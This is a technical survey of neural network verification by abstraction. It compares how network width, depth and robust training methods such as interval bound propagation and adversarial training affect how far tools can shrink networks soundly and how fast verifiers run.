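The first row looks far better than ARVerifier's initial networks, which had 96% to 109% of the neurons of MNIST networks with the same layer sizes, but ARVerifier's experiments used radii of 0.02 and 0.05. Also, most of the neurons that Ladner and Althoff removed from ReLU networks were always off. For the 6 × 200 ReLU network at radius 0.005, cutting the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the share of neurons left only from 55.0% to 56.2%. For the sigmoid network, the share rose from 37% to 64%, since its neurons get close to 0 and 1 without reaching them.

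The 6 × 200 ReLU network kept 56% of its neurons at radius 0.005, whereas the networks with 256 neurons per layer kept at most 15% at twice that radius. Shape and radius do not fully explain this difference, so the networks must also differ in some other way, possibly in training.

Ladner and Althoff's verifier carries a geometric description of all possible values through the network, so its running time depends strongly on the number of neurons. On ACAS Xu, reducing the number of neurons cut the time from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds. On a convolutional sigmoid network for MNIST, Ladner and Althoff also reduced the input from 784 pixels to 28 on average, and the time fell from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds. A verifier that spends most of its time splitting unstable neurons would probably gain less from such reductions.

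A small network can also be useless for a proof. Ladner and Althoff report that an earlier method, which replaces weights with intervals, can shrink an ACAS Xu network to ten neurons in total, but the output ranges then had a radius of up to 10¹⁷, far too wide to verify the required properties.

### Proofs for the abstraction step

All these guarantees assume that the software computes the smaller network correctly. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a way for an independent program to check this for Ladner and Althoff's reduction. The first part of the proof shows, layer by layer, that for every input in the region, the reduced network's possible outputs include the original's output. The second part is Marabou's proof that the reduced network has no counterexample. Together they prove the property for the original network.

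Marabou requires ordinary constraints, so the paper gives two ways to encode an interval bias. The first replaces the equation for a neuron's sum with two inequalities, one for each end of the interval. The second treats the uncertain part of the bias as an extra input that ranges over the interval.

An example in the paper shows why such checks matter. Three hidden neurons have the bounds [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11] and feed the output with weights 1, 1 and −5. Removing them should add −5·[0.09, 0.11] = [−0.55, −0.45] to the output's bias, but the paper's constraints for Marabou use the output's own bounds, [−0.05, 0.45], instead. At the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the original network gives 0.2, but these constraints allow only values of at least 0.6, so they don't describe a sound abstraction. This is probably a slip in the example, since the interval is correct in the proof rules. A checker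 that recomputed the interval from the original weights and bounds would reject these constraints.

According to the paper, smaller networks should give shorter proofs. Marabou's proof is a tree that grows with every case split, so deleting neurons that were always off may shorten the proof by a smaller fraction than it shrinks the network. The paper describes the framework as work in progress and leaves the implementation and measurements of proof size and checking time to future work.

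## Whether wider networks are easier to abstract

A wide layer seems likely to contain neurons that the network could do without. Chau and colleagues argue that people usually train networks with more neurons than the task needs, so these networks should contain redundancies that a tool can remove.

1. A wide network has more neurons than its task needs.
2. The surplus neurons resemble other neurons in the same layer.
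3. Neurons that resemble each other merge at little cost.
4. So a wide network shrinks more under abstraction than a narrow one.

The first premise has good support. The second depends on how people train the network, and the third becomes harder to meet as the layers get wider.

### How many neurons are surplus

In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) trained several kinds of network at a quarter, a half, one, two and four times their standard width and counted two kinds of surplus neuron. Prunable neurons are those that one can remove at random before more than a fifth of the predicted labels on the test set change. Redundant neurons are those left over once linear combinations of a smaller number account for 95% of the variance in a layer's values on the test set. On average, each doubling of the width more than doubled both counts, except for redundant neurons in Inception-v3,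 an image classifier, and prunable neurons in a network that had to memorize random labels.

The other neurons also increased in number, but more slowly. Suppose a layer of 100 neurons has 30 surplus ones, and their number grows by a factor of 2.2 each time the width doubles. At width 800, the layer has 319 surplus neurons, or 40% of the total. But the other 481 neurons are almost seven times as many as the original 70. Abstraction can therefore remove a larger percentage of a wider network and still leave the verifier with a larger network.

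DeepAbstract's results show the same pattern. Ashok and colleagues could remove a larger share of the neurons from wider networks, but the number left still rose, from 283 in the 6 × 50 network to about 2,300 in the 6 × 1,000 one. The number left depended less on the original width in layers near the output. When Ashok and colleagues let accuracy fall to about 95%, the last three hidden layers shrank to about 30 neurons each, whether they started with 50 or 500. They conjecture that a task needs some minimum number of neurons per layer.

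The size of the surplus also depends on the learning rule. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks of different widths to add numbers modulo 31 and compared an ordinary reference rule with one that equalizes the neurons' contributions. It measured the effective number of neurons in the first hidden layer, which equals the width if all neurons contribute equally.

| Width | Effective neurons, reference rule | Effective neurons, equalizing rule |
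|---|---|---|
| 32 | 30 | 31 |
| 128 | 101 | 127 |
| 512 | 205 | 509 |
| 2,048 | 332 | 2,046 |

Test accuracy was at least 96% throughout. Under the reference rule, a network 64 times as wide used 11 times as many neurons, which fits the first premise. Under the equalizing rule, networks of every width used nearly all the neurons in the layer, so a wide network for a simple task doesn't necessarily have idle neurons.

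### Chance resemblance needs few inputs

In a large enough layer, some neurons might have similar incoming weights by chance. How large the layer has to be depends on the number of inputs d. Only the direction of a ReLU neuron's incoming weights matters here, because rescaling takes care of their length, so one can picture m neurons as m random points on the surface of a sphere in d dimensions. A patch of radius r covers a share of the surface proportional to r^(d−1). A patch around one neuron will typically contain another when m·r^(d−1) is about 1, which gives a nearest gap of roughly

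r ≈ m^(−1/(d−1)).

This estimate leaves out constant factors. For comparison, two unrelated directions in many dimensions are about 1.4 apart.

| Neurons m | Inputs d | Estimated nearest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 0.38 |
| 800 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 784 | 0.995 |
| 1,000 | 784 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.99 |

Halving the gap between a typical neuron and its nearest neighbour takes 2^(d−1) times as many neurons, where d is the number of inputs. That is 16 times as many for five inputs and more than 500 trillion times as many for 50. The closest pair in a layer of m neurons has a smaller gap, because there are about m²/2 pairs to choose from. This gap scales like m^(−2/(d−1)), which for 50 neurons is 0.14 with five inputs and 0.99 with 784.

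In ACAS Xu networks, the first hidden layer has five inputs and every later layer has 50, the width of the layer before it. Widening all the layers therefore adds input dimensions as well as neurons, and the estimated gap grows from 0.92 at width 50 to 0.99 at width 1,000.

### Merging unrelated neurons costs more in wide layers

Suppose a neuron has n incoming weights, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n, which is a common scale for initial weights. If all n inputs are 1, the weighted sum has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whatever n is.

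Now merge two such inc neurons by taking the larger of each pair of weights. The larger of two independent normal draws lies on average 1/√π, or about 0.56, standard deviations above the mean, so each merged weight averages 0.56/√n. There are n of them, and the merged sum averages

n · 0.56/√n = 0.56√n.

The merge raises the sum by 5.6 on average with 100 inputs and by 56 with 10,000 inputs, while an original neuron's sum varies by only about 1. After the ReLU, an original neuron's value averages 0.4. With 100 inputs, the merged neuron's value is about 5.6, and the neuron is almost always active.

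Choosing the best pair of neurons to merge hardly helps. A layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs, and merging the best one gives an error of about 4 instead of 5.6. With 10,000 neurons and inputs, there are about 50 million pairs, and the best one gives an error of about 54 instead of 56.

The worst case is when all the inputs are equal. If the inputs are the outputs of ReLUs whose sums are normally distributed around zero, about half of them are zero and the rest differ in size. The merge then raises the sum by √n/π standard deviations, which is 3.2 for 100 inputs and 32 for 10,000. This increase is smaller than in the worst case but still grows with the square root of the width.

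Merging dec neurons by elementwise minimum lowers the sum by just as much, but the ReLU stops the value at zero, so the merge can't lower the output by more than the neurons' own values. At n = 100, the merge amounts to deleting both neurons.

### What training does to the weights

Training moves a network's weights away from their random starting values, and how far they move depends on the scale of those values. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) describes two regimes for networks with one hidden layer. If the initial weights are large, the network is in the linear regime, where the relative change in its incoming weights during training tends to zero as the width grows. A very wide network in this regime fits its data with weights that still look random, so the √n calculation also applies after training.

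If the initial weights are small enough, their relative change during training grows without limit as the width increases, and the neurons condense: their incoming weights and biases gather around a few directions. Condensation is the best kind of redundancy for abstraction, because ReLU neurons with the same direction have proportional outputs and a tool can merge them without error. Xu, Zhang and Zhou trained 100 ReLU neurons to fit a sum of four ReLUs, with initial weights of about 0.0001. The neurons gathered in a few directions, and the number of directions rose during training.

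Small initial weights produce condensation but slow training down. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also produces it, and so does weight decay, a penalty on large weights. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed this for weight decay in a network of 200 neurons with large initial weights, learning a function that needed only two neurons. The network fitted its four data points best after 447 epochs (passes through the training data), when the neurons still pointed in many directions. They formed tight groups only by epoch 80,000. A developer who stops training once the network fits the data would therefore get hardly any condensation from weight decay.

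The clearest of these examples have a single input. With the bias, that makes two dimensions, in which 200 random directions already lie close together by chance. The evidence is thinner for networks of ordinary size:

- Chen and Luo (2024), in *On the dynamics of three-layer neural networks*, extend the theory for small initial weights to one more layer, under additional assumptions.
- *Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword* (2024) finds that if the initial scale stays fixed while the width grows, a small fraction of neurons can take arbitrarily long to align.
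- In ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers, Xu, Zhang and Zhou found condensation in the last convolutional layer but much less in the first.

Xu, Zhang and Zhou warn against expecting extreme condensation in every network. Merging partly condensed neurons can harm performance, and they suggest training the smaller network further to repair it. This is reasonable for compression but doesn't help abstraction, because the retrained network no longer has a known relationship to the original.

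### Copies that are groups of neurons

In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) give evidence that wide layers contain redundant groups of neurons. They kept a random group of neurons in the last hidden layer, set the rest of the layer to zero and measured accuracy without retraining. Above a certain size, the group alone classified almost all the training data correctly. They call such a group a clone.

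| Task | Neurons in the last hidden layer | Approximate size of the smallest clone | Clones that fit in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even MNIST digit | 512 | 50 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 100 | 5 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes of photograph) | 1,024 | 200 | 5 |

A linear map can reconstruct the whole layer's values from one clone, and the small errors that remain look like independent noise. Adding neurons to a clone improves its accuracy in the same way that averaging repeated measurements does. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (2025) describes a related finding by Nanda and others (2023) that removing random neurons from the intermediate layers of pretrained networks hardly lowered accuracy on later tasks.

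This supports a weaker claim than the second premise. Clones resemble each other as groups, but none of the 50 or 200 neurons in a clone has to resemble any single neuron elsewhere. To use this redundancy, a tool has to replace neurons with linear combinations of other neurons, as LiNNA does, and must still bound the error over the whole input region.

Clones also appear only under certain conditions. Doimo and colleagues found them in networks they trained with weight decay until the training error reached zero. A wide CIFAR-10 network trained without weight decay had none. A classifier trained on ImageNet's thousand classes of photographs also had none, even with 8,192 neurons in its last hidden layer. It still misclassified about 8% of the training images, which suggests that even this width was too small for duplicates to form.

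Extra neurons can also be useful rather than redundant. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) widened networks while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant, and accuracy consistently rose. They attribute the gain to reduced interference between features that would otherwise share a neuron. Splitting a neuron's weights at random among several sparser neurons worked nearly as well as splitting them based on knowledge of the task.

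Merging sparse neurons of this kind gives a loose upper bound. Suppose two inc neurons have incoming weights (2, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, −1) and outgoing weights of 1, and the inputs range from 0 to 1. Together the neurons contribute at most 4 to the next layer. Merging them takes the elementwise maximum of the incoming weights, (2, 0, 2, 0), which drops both negative weights, and sums the outgoing weights to 2. The merged neuron can therefore contribute up to 8.

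### Merging noisy copies or averaging them

Even when neurons do resemble each other, the resemblance has to be very close in a wide layer. Take two neurons whose weights have the same random distribution as before, but let corresponding weights have correlation ρ. For weights that average zero, ρ is about the same as the cosine similarity that studies of condensation report. The larger of two correlated draws averages √((1−ρ)/π) standard deviations, so with inputs of 1 the merge raises the sum by

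0.56√(n(1−ρ)).

| Correlation ρ | Rise with 100 inputs | Rise with 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 | 56 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 18 |
| 0.99 | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| 0.999 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| 0.9999 | 0.056 | 0.56 |

With 10,000 inputs, merging neurons with a correlation ρ of 0.99 raises the sum by more than five times its normal variation, even though the neurons would look identical on most plots. If a layer gets 100 times as many inputs, 1 − ρ must be 100 times smaller to keep the increase the same relative to that variation.

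As the number of copies of a neuron grows, their average becomes more accurate, but a neuron merged under the inc rule becomes less accurate. Suppose k neurons compute the same value plus independent noise of standard deviation σ. The average of 10 copies has noise of standard deviation 0.32σ, and the average of 100 has 0.1σ. The inc rule requires the merged neuron's value to be at least as high as every copy's. The highest of 10 copies is on average 1.5σ above the shared value, and the highest of 100 is 2.5σ above it.

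*Partial Fusion of Neural Networks* (2026) matched the neurons of two separately trained networks and averaged their weights. With 25 neurons per layer, the combined network had an accuracy of 64.7%, compared with about 95% for the originals. With 400 neurons per layer, the gap was less than one percentage point. Wider layers were easier to align, but the experiment measured accuracy, and an averaged network's output can be lower than the original's.

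Averaging can nevertheless be sound, at least in the last hidden layer of a network with one output. Two neurons there with equal outgoing weights can be merged into one that has the average of their incoming weights and the sum of their outgoing weights. Because ReLU is convex, the merged neuron's value is never higher than the average of the two original values, which is what soundness requires for dec neurons. For example, if y = 10 − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) with inputs between 0 and 1, averaging gives 10 − 2·ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/2), which equals the original for all these inputs. Merging by elementwise minimum instead gives incoming weights (0, 0), so the output is 10 for every input.

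For inc neurons, averaging can be unsound because the averaged neuron's value can be too low. If two neurons have input sums of 1 and −1, their values are 1 and 0, which average 0.5, but the averaged neuron's value is ReLU(0) = 0. The shortfall is at most d/4, where d is the largest difference between the two sums over the region, so adding d/4 to the averaged neuron's value restores soundness. Unequal outgoing weights only require a weighted average and a slightly different correction. In earlier layers, each neuron has many outgoing weights, and the method works directly only if these weights are proportional across the neurons to be merged.

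So averaging can merge noisy copies soundly, but only with a bound on d. A small input region makes this bound tighter. In a first hidden layer with 784 pixel inputs and ρ = 0.99, moving each pixel by up to 0.02 changes the difference between the two sums by at most about 0.06. The elementwise maximum, which has to hold for all non-negative inputs, raises the sum by 1.6 if every pixel is 1. In later layers the region is no longer a simple box, and the bounds on d become looser. Ladner and Althoff note that 80% to 90% of the neurons remain when methods that group neurons by their values on data have to give formal error bounds.

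### Exact copies that the merge rule misses

Some wide networks contain neurons that always have the same output but different incoming weights. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) works out every way to widen a network by replacing each neuron with several exact copies. The weights into a copy from all the copies of one neuron in the preceding layer must add up to the same total for every copy, but that total can be divided among them in any way.

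In the earlier example, a feeds p and b feeds q, each with weight 1. Suppose that a and b are exact copies with the value v. Then p and q are exact copies too, but their incoming weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Merging p and q first gives a neuron with the value 2v instead of v, whereas merging a and b first makes the merge of p and q exact. ARVerifier gives priority to merging later layers, which is the less precise order here.

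*Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (2021) avoids the problem by comparing the total weight each neuron receives from each group in the preceding layer, so p and q count as equivalent once a and b form a group.

Outgoing weights can also prevent a tool from merging identical neurons. Casper and colleagues construct a network with duplicated neurons whose outgoing weights are large and nearly cancel. If two identical neurons have outgoing weights of 5 and −4, they act together like one neuron with weight 1. Sign-based tools label one inc and the other dec, and they never merge neurons with different labels. If a tool merges the inc copy with a third neuron instead, the outgoing weight multiplies any error in the copy's value by 5. Adding up the outgoing weights of proportional neurons before assigning the labels removes such pairs without introducing any error.

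### Why depth is different from width

Extra width adds neurons that a tool may be able to merge, whereas extra depth adds layers through which the errors of earlier merges have to pass. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* bounds the error ε′ after a layer in terms of the error ε before it. For a ReLU network,

ε′ = aε + b,

where a is the number of neurons in the preceding layer times the largest weight. The second term, b, is the error that the layer's own merges add. It grows with the tolerance δ and with the number of groups in the preceding layer, but not with the number of neurons in each group.

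In the ideal case, widening a network does not worsen this bound. If we copy every neuron of a narrow network k times and divide each weight evenly among the copies, the preceding layer has k times as many neurons and its largest weight is k times smaller, so a stays the same. But if the weights are random with standard deviation 1/√n, the largest is well above 1/√n, so a is more than 10 for 100 neurons and more than 100 for 10,000.

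The actual growth under the inc and dec rule is slower than this but still large. In an ordinary network, errors pass through weights of both signs and partly cancel. Sign splitting removes this cancellation, because one inc neuron feeds another only through positive weights. Interval bounds lose cancellation in a similar way. About half of a neuron's n incoming weights are positive, and these average 0.8/√n. If every inc neuron in a layer is too high by e, the weighted sum of each inc neuron in the next layer is too high by about 0.4√n·e.

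| Neurons per layer | Error after one more layer | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4e | 16e | 64e |
| 10,000 | 40e | 1,600e | 64,000e |

Ashok and colleagues' bound for DeepAbstract has the same form. The error in each layer is at most the preceding layer's error multiplied by the weights, plus the distance between the layer's own neurons and their representatives.

Depth does not seem to affect redundancy. Casper and colleagues found no consistent relation between a layer's depth and its surplus neurons, and the share of neurons that DeepAbstract removed did not rise steadily with the number of layers. But several experiments found more redundancy near the output. DeepAbstract compressed the later layers most, the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 condensed more than the first, and Doimo and colleagues found their clones in the last hidden layer.

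The last hidden layer is also the easiest to merge. Merging errors there pass through no further hidden layers, its neurons need no sign splitting when there is a single output, and averaging works. But widening that layer alone does not guarantee redundancy. When Doimo and colleagues widened only the last hidden layer of a network too narrow to fit its training data, test accuracy did not improve.

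### A controlled test of width

A direct test of the argument would be to train networks of several widths on the same task, with the same depth and training, and verify the same properties on all of them. For each width, one would record the size ratio at the start and when the query is settled, the number of neurons left, and the time compared with the back-end verifier alone.

Training networks of different widths in the same way requires changing the scale of their initial weights with the width. Xu, Zhang and Zhou write the standard deviation of these weights as m^(−γ), where m is the width, and recommend keeping γ fixed. With γ = 1/2, the standard deviation is 0.1 at width 100 and 0.01 at width 10,000. Keeping it at 0.1 for the wider network would change γ to 1/4, which can move the network into another regime. The test should therefore cover more than one value of γ, with and without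 weight decay, and training should continue well after the network fits its data.

If the wider networks have larger margins between their outputs and the query's threshold, even a crude abstraction will be enough to verify them, and width will seem to help. One remedy is to set each threshold at the same relative distance above the largest output that an attack can find.

Several experiments contain part of this design.

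| Experiment | Widths | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Ashok and colleagues | 50 to 1,000 per layer | neurons removed with at most one point of accuracy lost |
| Casper and colleagues | a quarter to four times the standard width | prunable and redundant neurons on test data |
| Doimo and colleagues | up to 8,192 in the last hidden layer | accuracy of random groups of neurons |
| *Grokking Can Be Steered* | 32 to 2,048 | effective number of neurons |
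| *Partial Fusion of Neural Networks* | 25 to 400 per layer | accuracy after averaging two networks |

None of these studies recorded the size ratio of a sound abstraction at more than one width, and no one else seems to have published such a comparison. DeepAbstract comes closest, since Ashok and colleagues trained all their networks on MNIST with the same optimizer and settings. But they usually stopped after at most ten epochs, which leaves little time for clones or condensed groups to form, and they tested the transfer of proofs only at width 300. An easy first step would be to repeat that test at widths 50, 100, 200 and 1,000, with error bounds that hold over the whole region.

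## What robust training does to a network's abstraction

Two networks of the same width can differ greatly in how many neurons a tool can remove. Training determines which neurons switch on, how large the weights are and how far the right answer's score exceeds the others. Robust training changes all three because, unlike ordinary training, it penalizes errors on slightly altered copies of the training images as well as on the originals.

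### The min–max loss

Let f be the network, θ its weights and biases, x an image, y its correct class and L the loss. Robust training solves

min_θ E[ max_{|δ| ≤ ε} L(f(x + δ), y) ],

where E is the average over the training data and δ changes each pixel by at most ε. The inner maximum finds the altered copy with the highest loss, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Computing the inner maximum exactly is about as hard as verifying the network, so developers estimate it. Adversarial training estimates it from below and certified training from above.

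Adversarial training repeats these steps for each batch of images:

1. Start from a random point in the region around the image.
2. Move the point a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and push it back into the region if it has left. Repeat several times.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss at the point reached.

Certified training replaces the attack with a computation that covers the whole region:

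1. Compute a range for every neuron that holds for all inputs in the region.
2. From these ranges, compute the smallest possible margin of the correct class over each rival.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss at these margins.

Developers usually start certified training with a radius near zero and raise it gradually. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) raised it over the first 20 of 70 epochs on MNIST in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark that compares training methods under equal conditions.

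### Interval bound propagation on one neuron

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the usual way to compute the ranges. If a layer's inputs have centres c and radii r, the sums entering the next neurons have centres Wc + b and radii |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU then acts on both ends of each range.

For an image with x₁ = x₂ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the sum inside the neuron v₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.6) has the centre 0.5 − 1 + 0.6 = 0.1 and the radius (1 + 2) · 0.1 = 0.3. The sum therefore lies between −0.2 and 0.4, so the neuron is unstable and v₁ lies between 0 and 0.4. These ranges are exact for a single neuron.

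The error appears when we combine neurons that share an input. Suppose we add a second neuron, v₂ = ReLU(x₁), which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the margin of the correct class over the only other class is m = 0.5 − 2v₁ + v₂. The cross-entropy loss is then ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

| Estimate | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Attack that stops halfway, at (0.55, 0.45) | 0.55 | 0.46 |
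| True worst case, at (0.6, 0.4) | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| IBP | 0.10 | 0.64 |

IBP combines v₁ = 0.4 with v₂ = 0.4, but no input produces both, because the first requires x₁ = 0.6 and the second requires x₁ = 0.4. Adversarial training would lower the loss of 0.46 and could miss the worst case. Certified training would lower the loss of 0.64, which overestimates the worst-case loss but can never underestimate it.

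Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, concede that interval bounds can be weak for networks in general, but they found that training with a suitable loss and schedule changes the network until the bounds become tight. The method is still in use, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes it as bounding the differences between the correct class's score and the other classes' scores.

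### Why certified training switches neurons off

The same neuron shows what the loss encourages. Moving only its bias gives the following ranges:

| Bias | Range of the sum | State | Range of v₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 to 0.6 | always on | 0 to 0.6 |
| 0.6 | −0.2 to 0.4 | unstable | 0 to 0.4 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 to 0 | always off | 0 |

A neuron that is always off adds no uncertainty. With the bias at 0.2, IBP's margin rises from 0.1 to 0.9. But v₁ counts in favour of the rival class, so the network may need it to recognise images of that class.

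In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) observed this bias towards inactive neurons in IBP training and found that it was worse when the radius rose quickly. They consider it a defect because too many dead neurons reduce what the network can learn. Their remedies include batch normalization in every layer, which recentres the sums around zero, and a penalty that balances the neurons' states early in training. But inactive neurons help abstraction, since a tool can delete a neuron that is always off without any error. Training methods that reduce the bias could therefore leave fewer neurons to delete.

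*How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) argues that unstable neurons are the main source of looseness in the bounds used for certified training, because the approximation of a ReLU is much looser for an unstable neuron than for a stable one. It also links a higher number of unstable neurons to a larger gap in error between certified and adversarial training.

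### Measuring how tight the bounds are

Mao and colleagues measure tightness as the width of the smallest box that contains the network's outputs divided by the width of the box that IBP computes. A value of 1 means that IBP is exact, and a value near 0 means that its ranges are far too wide. While no neuron changes state, the two widths for the layers' weight matrices W₁ to W_L are proportional to

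|W_L ⋯ W₁| · 1 and |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| · 1,

where 1 is a vector of ones and the matrices include only neurons that are on at the image. The first expression takes absolute values after multiplying the matrices, so paths of opposite sign can cancel. The second takes them before multiplying, so nothing cancels.

In the worked example, the margin near the image is 4x₂ − x₁ − 0.7. Changing each input by up to ε can change the margin by up to 5ε, while IBP allows for 7ε, so the tightness is 5/7, or about 0.71. The gap comes from x₁, which lowers the margin by 2 per unit through v₁ and raises it by 1 per unit through v₂. This local measure becomes approximate once neurons change state. On a small MNIST network, it differed from the exact value by less than 0.5% up to the training radius of 0.05, and by 2.2% at a radius of 0.1.

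For a linear network with one hidden layer of d neurons and random weights, the expected tightness is about √(π/(2d)), which is 0.125 for 100 neurons and 0.056 for 500. Tightness falls exponentially with depth. Rescaling the weights doesn't change it.

Training with IBP raises tightness. Mao and colleagues prove, for linear networks under certain conditions, that a small training step that reduces the extra loss from the IBP ranges doesn't reduce tightness. They then trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at two radii and compared five methods. PGD is adversarial training with projected gradient descent. COLT combines adversarial and certified training without IBP, IBP-R adds IBP as a weak penalty to adversarial training, and SABR applies IBP only to a small box around an adversarial input. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers. Certified accuracy is the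 share of test images for which a verifier proved robustness.

| Training | Radius | Tightness | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not reported |
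| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

At both radii, every increase in tightness came with lower accuracy. IBP's accuracy was 18 points below PGD's at 2/255 and 27 points below at 8/255. IBP-R had the best certified accuracy at 2/255 with a tightness of only 0.033, so high tightness wasn't necessary there. At 8/255, where the unavoidable uncertainty is larger, the two methods with high tightness did best.

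Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP, and the share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at seven layers. Tightness fell up to that depth and rose beyond it, which they interpreted as a sign of stronger regularization. Widening the seven-layer network from half to 16 times its standard width steadily raised the certified share, with diminishing returns, and slowly reduced tightness. These results support choosing a wide network of moderate depth.

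### Consistent signs and sign splitting

High tightness might help abstraction because it constrains the signs of the weights. The condition for exact IBP bounds on a linear network is close to the condition for avoiding sign splitting. A network with a tightness of 0.98 must have little cancellation between its active paths, so its weights may be nearly consistent with a set of inc and dec labels.

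But each path affects tightness in proportion to its size, while splitting depends only on signs. Suppose an inc neuron has 49 outgoing weights of 1 to inc neurons and one of −0.01 to another inc neuron. The negative weight hardly affects the tightness, but it forces the tool to split the neuron and, in a fully connected network, every neuron before it.

Deleting that weight would be sound because the neuron's value is never negative, so removing the weight can only raise the value it feeds, and therefore the output. The error at that point is 0.01 times the neuron's value. For a dec neuron, deleting a weight of the wrong sign would lower the output, so the tool would have to replace the weight by adding its largest possible contribution to the next neuron's bias. Networks trained with IBP are natural candidates for this step, but Mao and colleagues measured tightness, not the growth from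 splitting.

### How each change affects each kind of reduction

Certified training could help a tool shrink a network in six ways, but not every method benefits from each of them.

| Change | Exact removal of stable neurons | Replacing neurons with intervals | Merging under the inc and dec rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower ranges | more neurons provably stable | smaller error | no direct gain |
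| More neurons always off | no error | no error | fewer inputs over which weight gaps add up |
| More neurons always on | no error | gain only if their ranges are narrow | no direct gain |
| Smaller weights | gain only if ranges narrow | smaller error | smaller error, perhaps with a smaller margin |
| Wider margins | not needed | tolerate more error | tolerate more error |
| More consistent signs | not needed | not needed | less splitting |

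Narrower ranges do little to reduce the merge rule's error, which depends on the size of the preceding layer's values, not on how much they vary. In the earlier example, merging all three inc neurons raised the output from 28 to 48 at the single input (1, 0), so shrinking the region to that point would not remove the error. The error from interval replacement does shrink with the ranges, and it is zero when the region is a single point. A network that varies little around each image is therefore a good candidate for Ladner and Althoff's method but not necessarily for CEGAR-NN.

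Smaller weights help only if the margin does not shrink along with them. Shi and colleagues start IBP training from weights with a standard deviation of √(2π)/n, where n is the number of inputs to the neuron, so that the ranges neither grow nor shrink from layer to layer. With the common Xavier initialization, the ranges grow by a factor of √n/4 per layer, or 45 for 32,768 inputs. With Shi and colleagues' initialization, merging two unrelated neurons with n inputs of 1 raises the sum by about 1.4 whatever n is, instead of by 0.56√n with Xavier. But the sums also shrink, to a standard deviation of 2.5/√n, so with 10,000 inputs the error is still 56 times their standard deviation.

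Robust training allows a coarser abstract network most directly by widening the margins. In the worked example, if training raises the IBP margin from 0.1 to 0.9, the loss falls from 0.64 to 0.34, and an abstraction could then add up to 0.9 to the rival's lead before the proof failed. Certified training raises the worst-case margin, but it can also lower the margin on the original image because the network fits the data less well.

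### Robust networks and verification time

Certified training makes networks easier to verify, but the evidence for adversarial training is mixed. Mao, Balauca and Vechev trained a seven-layer convolutional network with each method and ran the verifier MN-BaB on it. MTL-IBP, one of the best methods in their comparison, minimizes a weighted mix of the adversarial loss and the IBP loss. The third column gives the share of test images that the network classifies correctly even under attack.

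| Data and radius | Training | Resists attack | Certified | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | PGD | 98.97% | about 0 | 99.47% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 98.27% | 98.26% | 98.87% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | MTL-IBP | 98.44% | 98.37% | 99.18% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 72.41% | about 0 | 88.67% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 56.10% | 55.99% | 67.49% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 67.69% | 64.41% | 78.82% |

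On MNIST the networks resist attack almost equally well, but the verifier could prove this only for the certified ones. "About 0" means that it proved robustness for none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about a quarter.

Verifiers can sometimes handle adversarially trained networks. One network that Zhong and colleagues tested was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 62,464 neurons, trained with PGD. α,β-CROWN settled 36 of its 37 queries within 300 seconds each, at a radius of about 2/255. But these queries came from a competition, and Zhong and colleagues had left out those with counterexamples. The network and verifier also differed from those in *CTBENCH*.

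The number of unstable neurons explains much of the difference. Mao, Balauca and Vechev estimated this number by sampling 50 altered copies of each image and counting the neurons that changed state. On MNIST, adversarial and certified training both gave far fewer unstable neurons than standard training. At radius 0.1, IBP gave a third as many as EDAC, an improved form of adversarial training. Sampling can only undercount unstable neurons, so the true numbers may be higher.

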